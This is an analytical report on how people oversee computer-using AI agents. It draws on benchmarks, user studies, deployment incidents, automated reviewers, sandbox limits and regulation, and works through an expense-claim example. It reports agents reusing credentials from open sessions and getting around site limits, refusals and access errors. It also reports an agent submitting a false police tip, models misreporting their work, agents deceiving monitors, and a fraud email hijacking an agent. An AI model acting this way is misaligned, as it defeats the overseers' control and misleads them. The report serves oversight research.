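GPT-5.5 worked mostly through code, so it had fewer chances to misread anything. That doesn't explain the result for Opus 4.7, which used the visible interface in more tasks than MiniMax M3 did (81% against 68%) but had fewer problems with it. Each model attempted each task only once, so the small differences in the last row may be noise.

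There are exceptions to the pattern. A drifting pop-up is obvious to any person, yet agents still miss it because the screen changes before their click arrives. Most of the failures that the OSWorld 2.0 team describes are less conspicuous, though:

- **Dropped constraints.** The agent forgets a required file format or naming rule from the instructions. The finished file opens normally, so a reviewer has to compare it with the original request.
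- **Missed messages.** On the purchase-order task, Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed a colleague's approval. A manager who opens that spreadsheet finds a tidy list, with nothing to indicate that a message is missing from it.
- **Guessing instead of asking.** An application for a US exchange-visitor document includes a financial certificate for $12,000, although the programme costs $18,000. A careful agent stops and asks for a new certificate. Weaker runs submitted incomplete applications without asking for the missing evidence.
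- **Skipped checks.** An agent built a 3D model of a support bracket from an engineering drawing. The bracket looked reasonable, but its dimensions were wrong.

In all four cases, the main difficulty is recognizing a mistake, because the reviewer has to know what the result should have been. Working that out may take almost as much effort as doing the task.

Opening the saved files may not solve this. StateAct ends each run with a separate AI check that inspects the files without reading the agent's account of its work. In one case, the check found that the agent had saved only 8 of 14 calendar events. But it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly because it couldn't work out the correct values on its own. A person would have the advantage of knowing the business, but would also have to spot a wrong number somewhere in a complete document.

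### Work that the screen doesn't show

Agents can also do things that a person watching the screen is unlikely to see. OSWorld 2.0 examined 216 runs, one by GPT-5.5 and one by Opus 4.7 on each task. In 72 of them (33%), the agent bypassed the interface that users see. In 30 (14%), it extracted application data that the interface doesn't display. The table gives the number of runs with each behaviour, and some runs had more than one.

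| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Read hidden browser data | 14 | 14 |
| Read an application's internal database | 2 | 0 |
| Changed the system environment | 6 | 35 |
| Force-closed an application | 11 | 12 |
| Changed an application's internal data directly | 6 | 1 |
| Used a hidden API in place of the interface | 6 | 3 |
| Reused login credentials from an open session | 7 | 5 |

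A person watching the screen would notice an application suddenly closing, but not a script reusing the credentials from an open session. If the script submits a form, the completed form may never appear on the screen, so the person would have no chance to check it first.

Many of these actions may have been harmless, and reading hidden data can be a quick way to get the right answer. The team is concerned because agents tended to do these things after they met an obstacle, when a careful human assistant would have paused or asked for help.

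Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface in more runs than GPT-5.5 (45 against 27), even though it did much more of its work through the interface. So an agent that normally clicks through menus can stop working visibly when something blocks it, which is when a person would most want to see what it is doing.

### Watching for rare errors

Even when every error is visible, people find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never happens. Opus 4.7 took about 300 actions per task on OSWorld 2.0 when it worked one action at a time. Over tasks of that length, an agent that makes a serious error once every 50 actions would make six per task, while one that makes a serious error once every 5,000 actions would make one about every 17 tasks.

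At five seconds per action, someone watching the first agent would see a serious error about every four minutes, and someone watching the second would see one about every seven hours. Frequent errors remind the first person to pay attention, but the second could easily watch for a whole working day without seeing anything wrong.

Approval requests have the same problem. If the second agent asks for permission ten times per task, and every serious error it makes is in one of those requests, the person reviews about 166 harmless requests for every bad one.

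The better agent is still likely to be safer. The number of uncaught errors per task is:

uncaught errors = errors per task × (1 − *C*)

If a person catches 90% of the first agent's six errors per task, 0.6 get through. The second agent makes only 0.06 errors per task, so a tenth as many get through even if nobody is watching. Its advantage disappears if each remaining error does ten times as much damage, or if people give it ten times as many tasks.

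Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that automating the routine part of a job leaves people to supervise, but takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Later research found that reliable automation makes people complacent, so they monitor it less. People who are "out of the loop" also understand less about what the system is doing and are less able to take over.

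Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said they stopped checking the AI's work after deciding it was doing a good job. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. A third said their programming skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything.

### What people catch when they do check

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested how well people check an agent's work. They gave 36 people with basic or better Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, and on two it contained an error that an automatic check reported. On the remaining two, the code contained an error but passed the check. The instructions warned participants that passing the check didn't guarantee the code met every requirement.

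Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed the error, they still rated their confidence that the code was correct as 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they tried to check the agent's work beyond running the required test, for example by asking the agent to review its own code. But they produced evidence that could reveal the error in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't realise what the evidence meant. On one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

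Knowledge of Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

These figures may overstate how well people oversee agents, because the agent was wrong on two-thirds of the tasks, far more often than anyone would tolerate at work. When a silent error came straight after an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, though this is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. If attention does fade after a single success, it is unlikely to last through 17 tasks.

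Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that operates a web browser. Their system, Magentic-UI, displays the agent's plan, a description of each action and regular screenshots. It also asks for approval before irreversible actions. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once:

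| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online basket | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

People did best on the task where they could check the result by looking at the basket. Even there, one participant believed a log that recorded three added items, although the browser showed two. On the aquarium task, the agent failed to find the price for a child six times and estimated it instead. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

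In the second study, 12 people, most of whom had also been in the first, used three kinds of summary to judge whether finished answers were right. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain part of the gap in results.

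People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a problem for supervising agents by watching them work, because a more capable agent will probably take more sensible-looking steps even when its answer is wrong.

The third study, again with 12 people, tested an interface based on the list of requirements and assumptions. The researchers report the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between individual results. Participants found errors faster (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason not to judge an interface by how sure its users feel.

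Supervision helps with some problems. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined deceptive designs on websites, such as a pre-ticked box that adds an unwanted purchase. These tricks worked less often when a person oversaw the agent, but overseeing it took extra mental effort and led to attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate so closely on one thing that they miss others. A pre-ticked box is visible and easy to recognise once someone points it out, so it meets the first and third conditions better than a wrong allowance does.

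The timing of checks also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with an agent on multi-step tasks. Confirming its work at intermediate points, instead of only at the end, cut the time per task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The agent has less to redo if someone finds an error at step 10 rather than step 50. Earlier checks improve the fourth and fifth conditions, although the person still has to recognise the error.

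### When approval becomes a habit

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, asked users to confirm important actions and let them take over the browser at any time. These safeguards suited an agent that was slow and often visibly wrong, because users had time to read each request and good reason to expect a mistake.

Developers still use confirmations widely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how major agent platforms pause before consequential actions and wait for a person's explicit decision. It also reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, where people get used to the requests and start approving them without reading. An attacker could exploit this by producing many harmless requests, or by making a harmful action look harmless in the request's summary.

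Approval rates don't show how carefully people review. *Waypoint* (2026) cites the deployment of HULA, a coding system that shows engineers which files it plans to change and waits for their approval. The engineers approved 82% of the plans it generated. If 18% of the plans were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 82%. Someone who rejected 18% at random would also approve 82%, including most of the bad plans. To tell these reviewers apart, we would need to know which plans were bad.

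The engineers approved 82% of the plans and rejected the rest, which suggests some real scrutiny. But an agent can still do poor work after proposing a good plan. *Waypoint* reports that some participants spent less effort reviewing the agent's code because they assumed it had followed the plan.

Developers who use agents heavily combine approvals with other kinds of oversight. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it worked and reviewing the results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended on the risk, the task's complexity, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Several said they didn't always read the agent's reasoning closely, because there was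 too much of it or it took too long.

Checking an agent's work only briefly is often sensible, since a change that takes ten seconds to reverse isn't worth ten minutes of checking. But it is risky that people decide how closely to look partly by how well the agent has been doing, because a good record is little evidence about rare errors it hasn't made yet.

### Errors that nobody was watching for

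On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of those pages had a form for tips about a killing, and the model filled it in, indicating that it might have information.

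According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the form. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The tip was labelled as spam, which probably limited the harm, but Anthropic's own oversight played no part in that.

Anyone who had seen the page would easily have recognised the error, because an AI model shouldn't claim to have information about a murder. The second condition failed because nobody was looking. There was also no time to stop the form, which went straight to the police. Better screen reading would not have helped, since the model evidently found the form and completed it correctly, whereas a less capable agent might have got stuck partway through.

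Anthropic published a report on this and other cases on 9 October. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes one in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude also worked around restrictions on websites, both in tests and in the company's internal use. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which prevents such errors in those tests without relying on a person to catch them.

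Anthropic had already faced a more serious case. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that several models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. People who believe a test environment is sealed have little reason to check whether the agent is affecting anything outside.

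One person could not have watched every run in these large-scale tests. But ordinary users, too, increasingly leave agents to work alone for an hour or more. Most participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study said they would want to do something else while the agent worked and review the results later. They would then depend heavily on the agent's own account of what it had done.

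That account can leave out things the user needs to know. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test for systems that monitor agents over long tasks. The monitor has to find important choices that the agent didn't tell the user about, and point to the evidence so that the user can check. Asking the user about every small decision would defeat the purpose of delegating, but if the agent doesn't say that it estimated a ticket price, for example, the user may mistake the estimate for the actual price.

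An agent's account may also leave out a problem that hindered its work. For example, a person can usually replace a missing file easily if they know it's missing. But if the agent writes the report without the file and doesn't mention it, the user sees a finished document and has no reason to check whether anything was left out.

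## How oversight should change once agents use interfaces well

Asking people to watch more closely won't do much to catch a report that fails to mention a missing file. Some other forms of oversight don't depend on a person noticing something odd. A second model can check the agent's actions, the agent's account can block certain payments, or payments can have a one-day delay.

### One expense claim

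Suppose an employee returns from a three-day conference and asks an agent to claim back the costs. The agent finds the receipts in the employee's email, matches them with card charges, fills in the company's form, submits it and triggers the payment. The correct total is $880 plus a taxi fare. The agent claims $1,010, and four things go wrong along the way:

- It uses the daily allowance for a different city, which adds $90.
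- It can't find the taxi receipt, so it enters $40 as a guess and doesn't mention this.
- It reads an email from a fraudster with instructions to pay the money into a new bank account, and follows them.
- It has no access to the card statement, so it uses a manager's login from a session still open in the browser.

| Form of oversight | Wrong allowance | Guessed taxi fare | New bank account | Manager's login |
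|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Unlikely, since the figure looks normal | Unlikely | If the request shows both account numbers | Only if the agent asks first |
| Approval of a plan | No | No | No | No |
| Automated review | Only if the reviewer looks up the rate | Only if it looks for the receipt | Usually | Often |
| Limits on accounts and permissions | No | No | Yes, if the agent can pay only the account on file | Yes, if the agent can't reach that session |
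| A delay before payment | If someone checks during it | If someone checks during it | If someone checks during it | No |
| A check of the finished claim | Yes, against the allowance table | Yes, against the receipts | Yes, if it comes before payment | No, since the claim looks the same |

### Asking a person

Companies already use both approval of each action and approval of a plan. A plan takes a minute to read and can show that the agent has misunderstood the job, for instance if it plans to claim for the wrong trip. Plan approval would not catch the four errors here because they all arise after the agent starts work.

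OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy that tells them when they must pause and ask, for example before a purchase, so that they don't ask about every click. OpenAI reports that in the simulated workplaces described earlier, the policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

The policy works only if the model recognises when it has reached one of those points. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card*, a summary of OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, gives scores of 0.98 for confirming financial actions and 0.99 for other high-risk ones. The 7.4% comes from situations OpenAI deliberately made confusing, so a model that nearly always asks for confirmation in clear cases can still fail to ask in confusing ones.

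Agents can also make approval less disruptive. In OpenAI's Codex, an agent for coding and other computer work, Astra can ask a question and carry on with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. On the expense claim, it could ask about the taxi receipt while matching the hotel bill.

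### Asking a second model

OpenAI released Auto-review, its version of automated review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run commands. It has to request approval to do anything outside that area. Before Auto-review, users could either answer these requests themselves or give Codex full access, which removed the restrictions.

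*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that now answers Codex's approval requests. This agent considers what the user wanted, the company's security policy and the likely effect of the action. If it refuses, it gives Codex a reason, and in more than half of cases Codex then finds an acceptable way to continue. Repeated refusals end the run.

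The researchers illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review allowed 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Overall, the researchers say sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often.

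An approval rate of 99% could mean that the reviewer approves nearly everything, dangerous or not, so the researchers also tested the reviewer on invented dangerous cases. It refused 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overreached, for instance by weakening security settings, and 99.3% of those in which hostile text had led the agent to run an attacker's code or send data out. Including attacks that deleted or altered data lowered the 99.3% figure to 90.2%, though the researchers considered many of the missed cases minor.

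On requests that OpenAI staff had approved, Auto-review agreed 99.1% of the time, so it would refuse about nine in every 1,000 harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and Auto-review catches 90% of those, about one refusal in ten would be correct. A person who read only the refusals would therefore find a real problem far more often than someone who read every request.

Other companies use similar designs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a classifier checks actions before they run, without access to the agent's explanations for them. Google's browsing agent in Chrome has a second model that checks each proposed action. That model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so hostile text on the page can't reach it directly. Google also limits which sites the agent can act on during a task and has it ask the user before making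 purchases.

Microsoft gives more of the control to a company's IT department. Technology Record's *Issue 40* (2026) describes Agent 365, which registers a company's agents, controls what they can access and shows security staff what the agents are doing.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Auto-review changes the reviewer but not the sandbox or its limits on the agent's access, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Those limits are a separate form of oversight and are already widely used. By default, Codex has no network access, and the computer's operating system enforces the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's internal list of allowed and blocked internet destinations, with approval required for unfamiliar ones.

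For the expense claim, the company could let the agent pay only into the bank account already on file. The fraudster's email would then fail even if it fooled the agent, the reviewing model and the employee. The company could also give the agent its own browser profile, so that it never encounters the manager's open session.

A cap limits the damage from errors that nobody recognises. If the agent can pay out at most $5,000 a day and a fault goes unnoticed for three days, the company can lose no more than $15,000. But a cap won't stop the extra $90, and the rule about bank accounts will also block an employee who really has changed banks, so someone has to handle those exceptions.

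The software around the model needs to enforce these limits, because a model may treat a barrier as a problem to solve. OpenAI put its models in simulated offices where they ran into a warning or an access error. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes. In another test, which started just after Auto-review had refused a request, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Sol nearly always did this by retrying something similar.

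### Delaying and undoing

Delaying an irreversible action gives people time to cancel it. Finance departments already hold payments and pay in batches, and they could do the same with payments made by agents. How long a payment should wait depends on how much is at stake. Suppose one payment in 1,000 goes to the wrong account and a one-day hold lets someone catch half of those errors. On the $1,010 claim, the hold saves about 50 cents on average, which may not be worth making an employee wait. On a $50,000 supplier invoice, it saves $25.

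It makes sense to hold large payments and payments to new accounts, and let small routine ones through. A hold also has to prompt someone to check the payment. If the company simply releases every payment the next morning, employees wait for no benefit. A message to the employee's phone showing which account will receive the money would probably be enough to expose the fraud.

Undo works the same way for drafts and files. If an agent saves the claim as a draft, every figure can still be corrected, but submitting it may start an approval process that only the finance office can reverse.

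### Checking the finished claim

The wrong allowance and the guessed fare are easiest to catch at the end, provided the checker goes back to the original records. A short program can look up the city and dates in the allowance table and compute $180 instead of $270. Another rule can send any line without a receipt to a person. Neither check requires knowing how the agent worked, and neither becomes less reliable with repetition.

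Most work is harder to check than an expense claim. Even with expenses, a program can't easily tell whether a dinner was for business, so a model or a person has to judge. OpenAI has a model review every proposed change to the company's code. The company chose to let this reviewer miss somewhat more errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass slow or noisy checks.

Code reviews on GitHub got faster after AI reviewers arrived, but the added speed did not automatically make them better. This finding comes from research by Zhong, Noei, Adams and Zou, discussed by Daniel Vaughan (2026), that compared the periods before and after AI reviewers arrived. The research covered 1.02 million reviewed code changes in 207 projects from May 2022 to February 2026.

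A final check also can't undo what the agent has already done. By the time someone reads the claim, the agent has used the manager's login. The claim doesn't show this, so someone has to examine a log of the agent's actions to find it.

### Why Auto-review helped the better model less

At Astra's launch, OpenAI published results for both models on an internal computer-use safety test, with and without Auto-review. The agent fails if it causes harm it should have avoided, such as disclosing data or making an unauthorised purchase, but not if it only leaves a task unfinished.

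| Model | Failures without Auto-review | Failures with Auto-review | Relative reduction | Failures prevented per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% | 80% | 177 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% | 25% | 6 |

Astra had fewer failures to prevent, which explains most of the drop from 177 to six, but not why Auto-review caught a smaller percentage of them. If Auto-review had caught four in five of Astra's failures too, Astra's failure rate would have dropped to about 0.5%.

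The likeliest explanation is that Astra's remaining failures are of a different kind. Suppose some failures are obvious, and Auto-review catches 90% of them, while others are subtle, and it catches only 10%. If *a* is the share of a model's failures that are obvious, the relative reduction is:

*R* = 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*)

A reduction of 80% means that about 88% of Sol's failures were obvious, and a reduction of 25% means about 19% of Astra's were. Obvious failures would have fallen from 19.4% of tasks to about 0.5%, but subtle ones only from 2.6% to about 2%. The 90% and 10% are made up, but other plausible values give similar results. The better model has stopped making most of the mistakes that a reviewer would have caught.

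The confirmation policy works quite differently but shows the same pattern. It cut Sol's overall rate of unintended outcomes by 57%, from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's by only 12%, from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate of data leaks was about the same with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%).

Chance could also explain part of the result. If the test had 1,000 runs, Astra would have failed 24 times without Auto-review and 18 times with it, and a difference of six could easily be luck. The fall for Sol is far too large to be explained by luck.

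OpenAI also picked these tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so 2.4% isn't the chance that Astra will mishandle an ordinary expense claim. The test is better suited to comparing models and safeguards in the same difficult situations. But if a company picks tasks its older models failed, its newer model will tend to look better by comparison. OpenAI also acknowledges that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

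The comparison with other companies' models needs similar care, because OpenAI ran all the models in a generic harness, without the protections they normally have in products. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 9.5% of the time, Claude Opus 5 11.5% and Claude Fable 5 18.3%.

Astra without a reviewer failed less often (2.4%) than Sol with one (4.3%), and this comparison seems fairly safe. On this test, switching to the better-behaved agent reduced failures more than adding a reviewer to the worse one. A company that can use both still prevents six failures per 1,000 hard cases by adding Auto-review. Whether that justifies the expense depends on how serious each failure would be.

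### Shared blind spots

Auto-review caught 90.3% of the invented cases of overreach but removed only a quarter of Astra's failures. One possible reason is that models from the same company, trained on similar data, miss the same problems. If the agent treats an open session as fair to use, a related model may well approve. The figures don't prove this, since some of Astra's failures may have happened inside the sandbox, which Auto-review did not check.

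When a company relies on several checks, it matters a great deal whether they miss the same errors. Suppose the reviewing model misses 10% of errors and a person misses 61%, as people did with the silent errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment. If the misses are unrelated, about 6% of errors get past both. If the person also misses almost all the errors the model misses, nearly 10% get past both, and the person's review adds almost nothing.

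The second check should therefore work differently from the first. It could use a model from another company or, as Google's does, different information. The drawback of Google's approach is that a reviewer that can't see the page can't compare the claim with the receipts. For the allowance, the best second check is the short program that looks up the rate, rather than another model.

None of this would necessarily stop an agent that was trying to deceive its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. They also found cases in which testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. For Astra, OpenAI also added classifiers that read the agent's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. Monitors that depend on reading a model's reasoning may catch less as models become better at controlling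 what they write there.

### Rules that get in the way

Strict rules can make an agent less safe by leading people to switch the rules off. Some Codex users got tired of approving actions and chose full access. Others wrote exceptions so broad that the rules offered little protection. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run nearly anything.

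OpenAI says that its newer safeguards on Astra can also slow or stop harmless tasks, including defensive security work. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in a product that a developer has built with Astra, the task stops.

This is a good argument against asking people to approve everything, but a weaker one against limiting what the agent can do. When every click needs approval, everyone is interrupted and soon stops reading the requests. Restricting payments to the account on file interrupts only the few employees who have changed banks.

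### Answering for work nobody did

If the agent files every claim and a model checks each one, the finance manager is still responsible for the result but may no longer know how the allowances work. Bainbridge's warning about automation applies more strongly as agents improve, because managers have fewer failures to learn from.

One remedy is to have staff process a small random sample of claims by hand and compare their results with the agent's. If a team processes 200 claims a month, doing ten by hand would take perhaps an afternoon. This keeps people familiar with the rules and gives an estimate of how often the agent is wrong. It won't preserve every skill, and a company under pressure to cut costs may drop it because it will appear to achieve nothing on most days.

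Asking the agent to explain its work takes less effort but depends on the agent reporting honestly. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to misreport what it had done. When a task needed a search tool that didn't work, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. Better reporting helps with the taxi fare, because the employee could correct it in seconds if the agent mentioned that it had guessed.

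### The website's side

All of these measures protect the user or the user's employer. The Philadelphia police, who received a false tip from a Claude model, had no say in how Anthropic supervised it. A website often can't tell that its visitor is an agent, because an agent working in someone's own browser uses that person's login and its clicks arrive in the same form as a person's.

Engineers at the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, are working on a scheme called Web Bot Auth. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The website checks the signature and learns which company's agent is visiting. OpenAI already signs requests from its ChatGPT agent this way, but websites don't yet have a universal standard.

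A signature shows who runs the agent but not what the user allowed it to do. Google's proposed payment protocol addresses this by having the user sign a record of the permitted purchase, which the agent presents to the seller. For the expense claim, a similar record could state the employee's name, the trip and a maximum amount. The finance system could then refuse any claim the record doesn't allow.

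Identification also lets websites shut agents out, which gives some developers a reason to avoid it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent shops in customers' Amazon accounts, and accused the company of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same rights as the user. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent from customers' accounts, but an appeals court paused the order.

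The dispute matters for oversight because a user's approval may not be enough. An employee can allow an agent to use the company's travel site, but if the site's owner has forbidden agents, clicking a confirmation button doesn't settle whether the agent may use the site.

### What law and company policy require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Oversight measures must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but the article doesn't require a person to approve every action. Another article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority.

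An agent that files expense claims probably isn't high-risk under the Act, which reserves the term for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and some safety equipment. The same agent might count as high-risk if a company used it to judge employees' conduct.

The original deadline for these duties was 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed on later dates. High-risk uses such as hiring would have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028.

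Company policies are moving faster, though they bind only the companies that write them. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its models. The code would require models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) adds that the code would also bar them from hiding their reasoning.

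Under the draft, any breach of the code counts as a failure, even if the model finishes the task. An agent that filed a perfect expense claim with the manager's login would fail, although it would probably pass on a benchmark such as OSWorld.

The code is still a proposal. Microsoft opened it to public comment for six weeks and was not yet using it to train models (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide models from 2027. Even then, the code will only influence what models tend to do, so a company that wants to be sure an agent can't pay a stranger will still need to restrict the account.

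Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate policy already in force for its most advanced models, lists the abilities the company tracks. One is the ability to undermine human control so far that nobody could reliably direct the model or shut it down. An office deciding who approves expense claims would need a much lower threshold.

### When to change the arrangement

A finance department could begin by having a person approve every submission and payment. Later, a model could review routine claims, leaving people to review only large payments and new accounts. Eventually it might rely on limits, holds and random checks. The triggers below for moving between stages are proposals, and their numbers are only illustrative.

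| Measure | How to obtain it | Relax supervision if | Tighten it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict completion | Recheck a random sample of claims line by line | At least 98% are right in every line | Fewer than 95% are |
| Consequential errors | Look for wrong payments and unauthorised access in the agent's logs | None in 3,000 claims | One occurs |
| Errors found by people | Plant known errors in claims that staff review | Not a reason to relax by itself | Staff find fewer than half |
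| Errors found by the reviewing model | Give it errors that the current agent really made | It catches at least 90% | It catches fewer than half |

The partial score would be a poor substitute for strict completion, because if only the bank account on a claim is wrong, the money still goes to the wrong person.

The 3,000 claims come from a standard calculation. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, that chance must be no more than 5%, which gives roughly:

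*n* = 3 / *p*

For a rate of one in 1,000, *n* is about 3,000. A department with 200 claims a month would need 15 months to process that many, and by then it would probably have switched to a newer model. It could instead run the new model on old claims in a test copy of the finance system. OpenAI did something similar before releasing Astra, simulating more than 54,000 of its staff's Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Old claims won't contain new kinds of fraud, though, so the limits on payments should stay whatever the result.

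Planting errors measures how often human reviewers catch mistakes. If staff find 20 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. At that rate, asking for more approvals is unlikely to help, and the department would do better to add automatic checks or lower the payment cap.

Whoever sets a trigger also has to decide in advance what counts as success. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider either figure reliable. In the expense claim example, a correct total obtained with the manager's login shouldn't count towards the 98%. The department will only find out about the login if it keeps the logs and a person or a program reads them.
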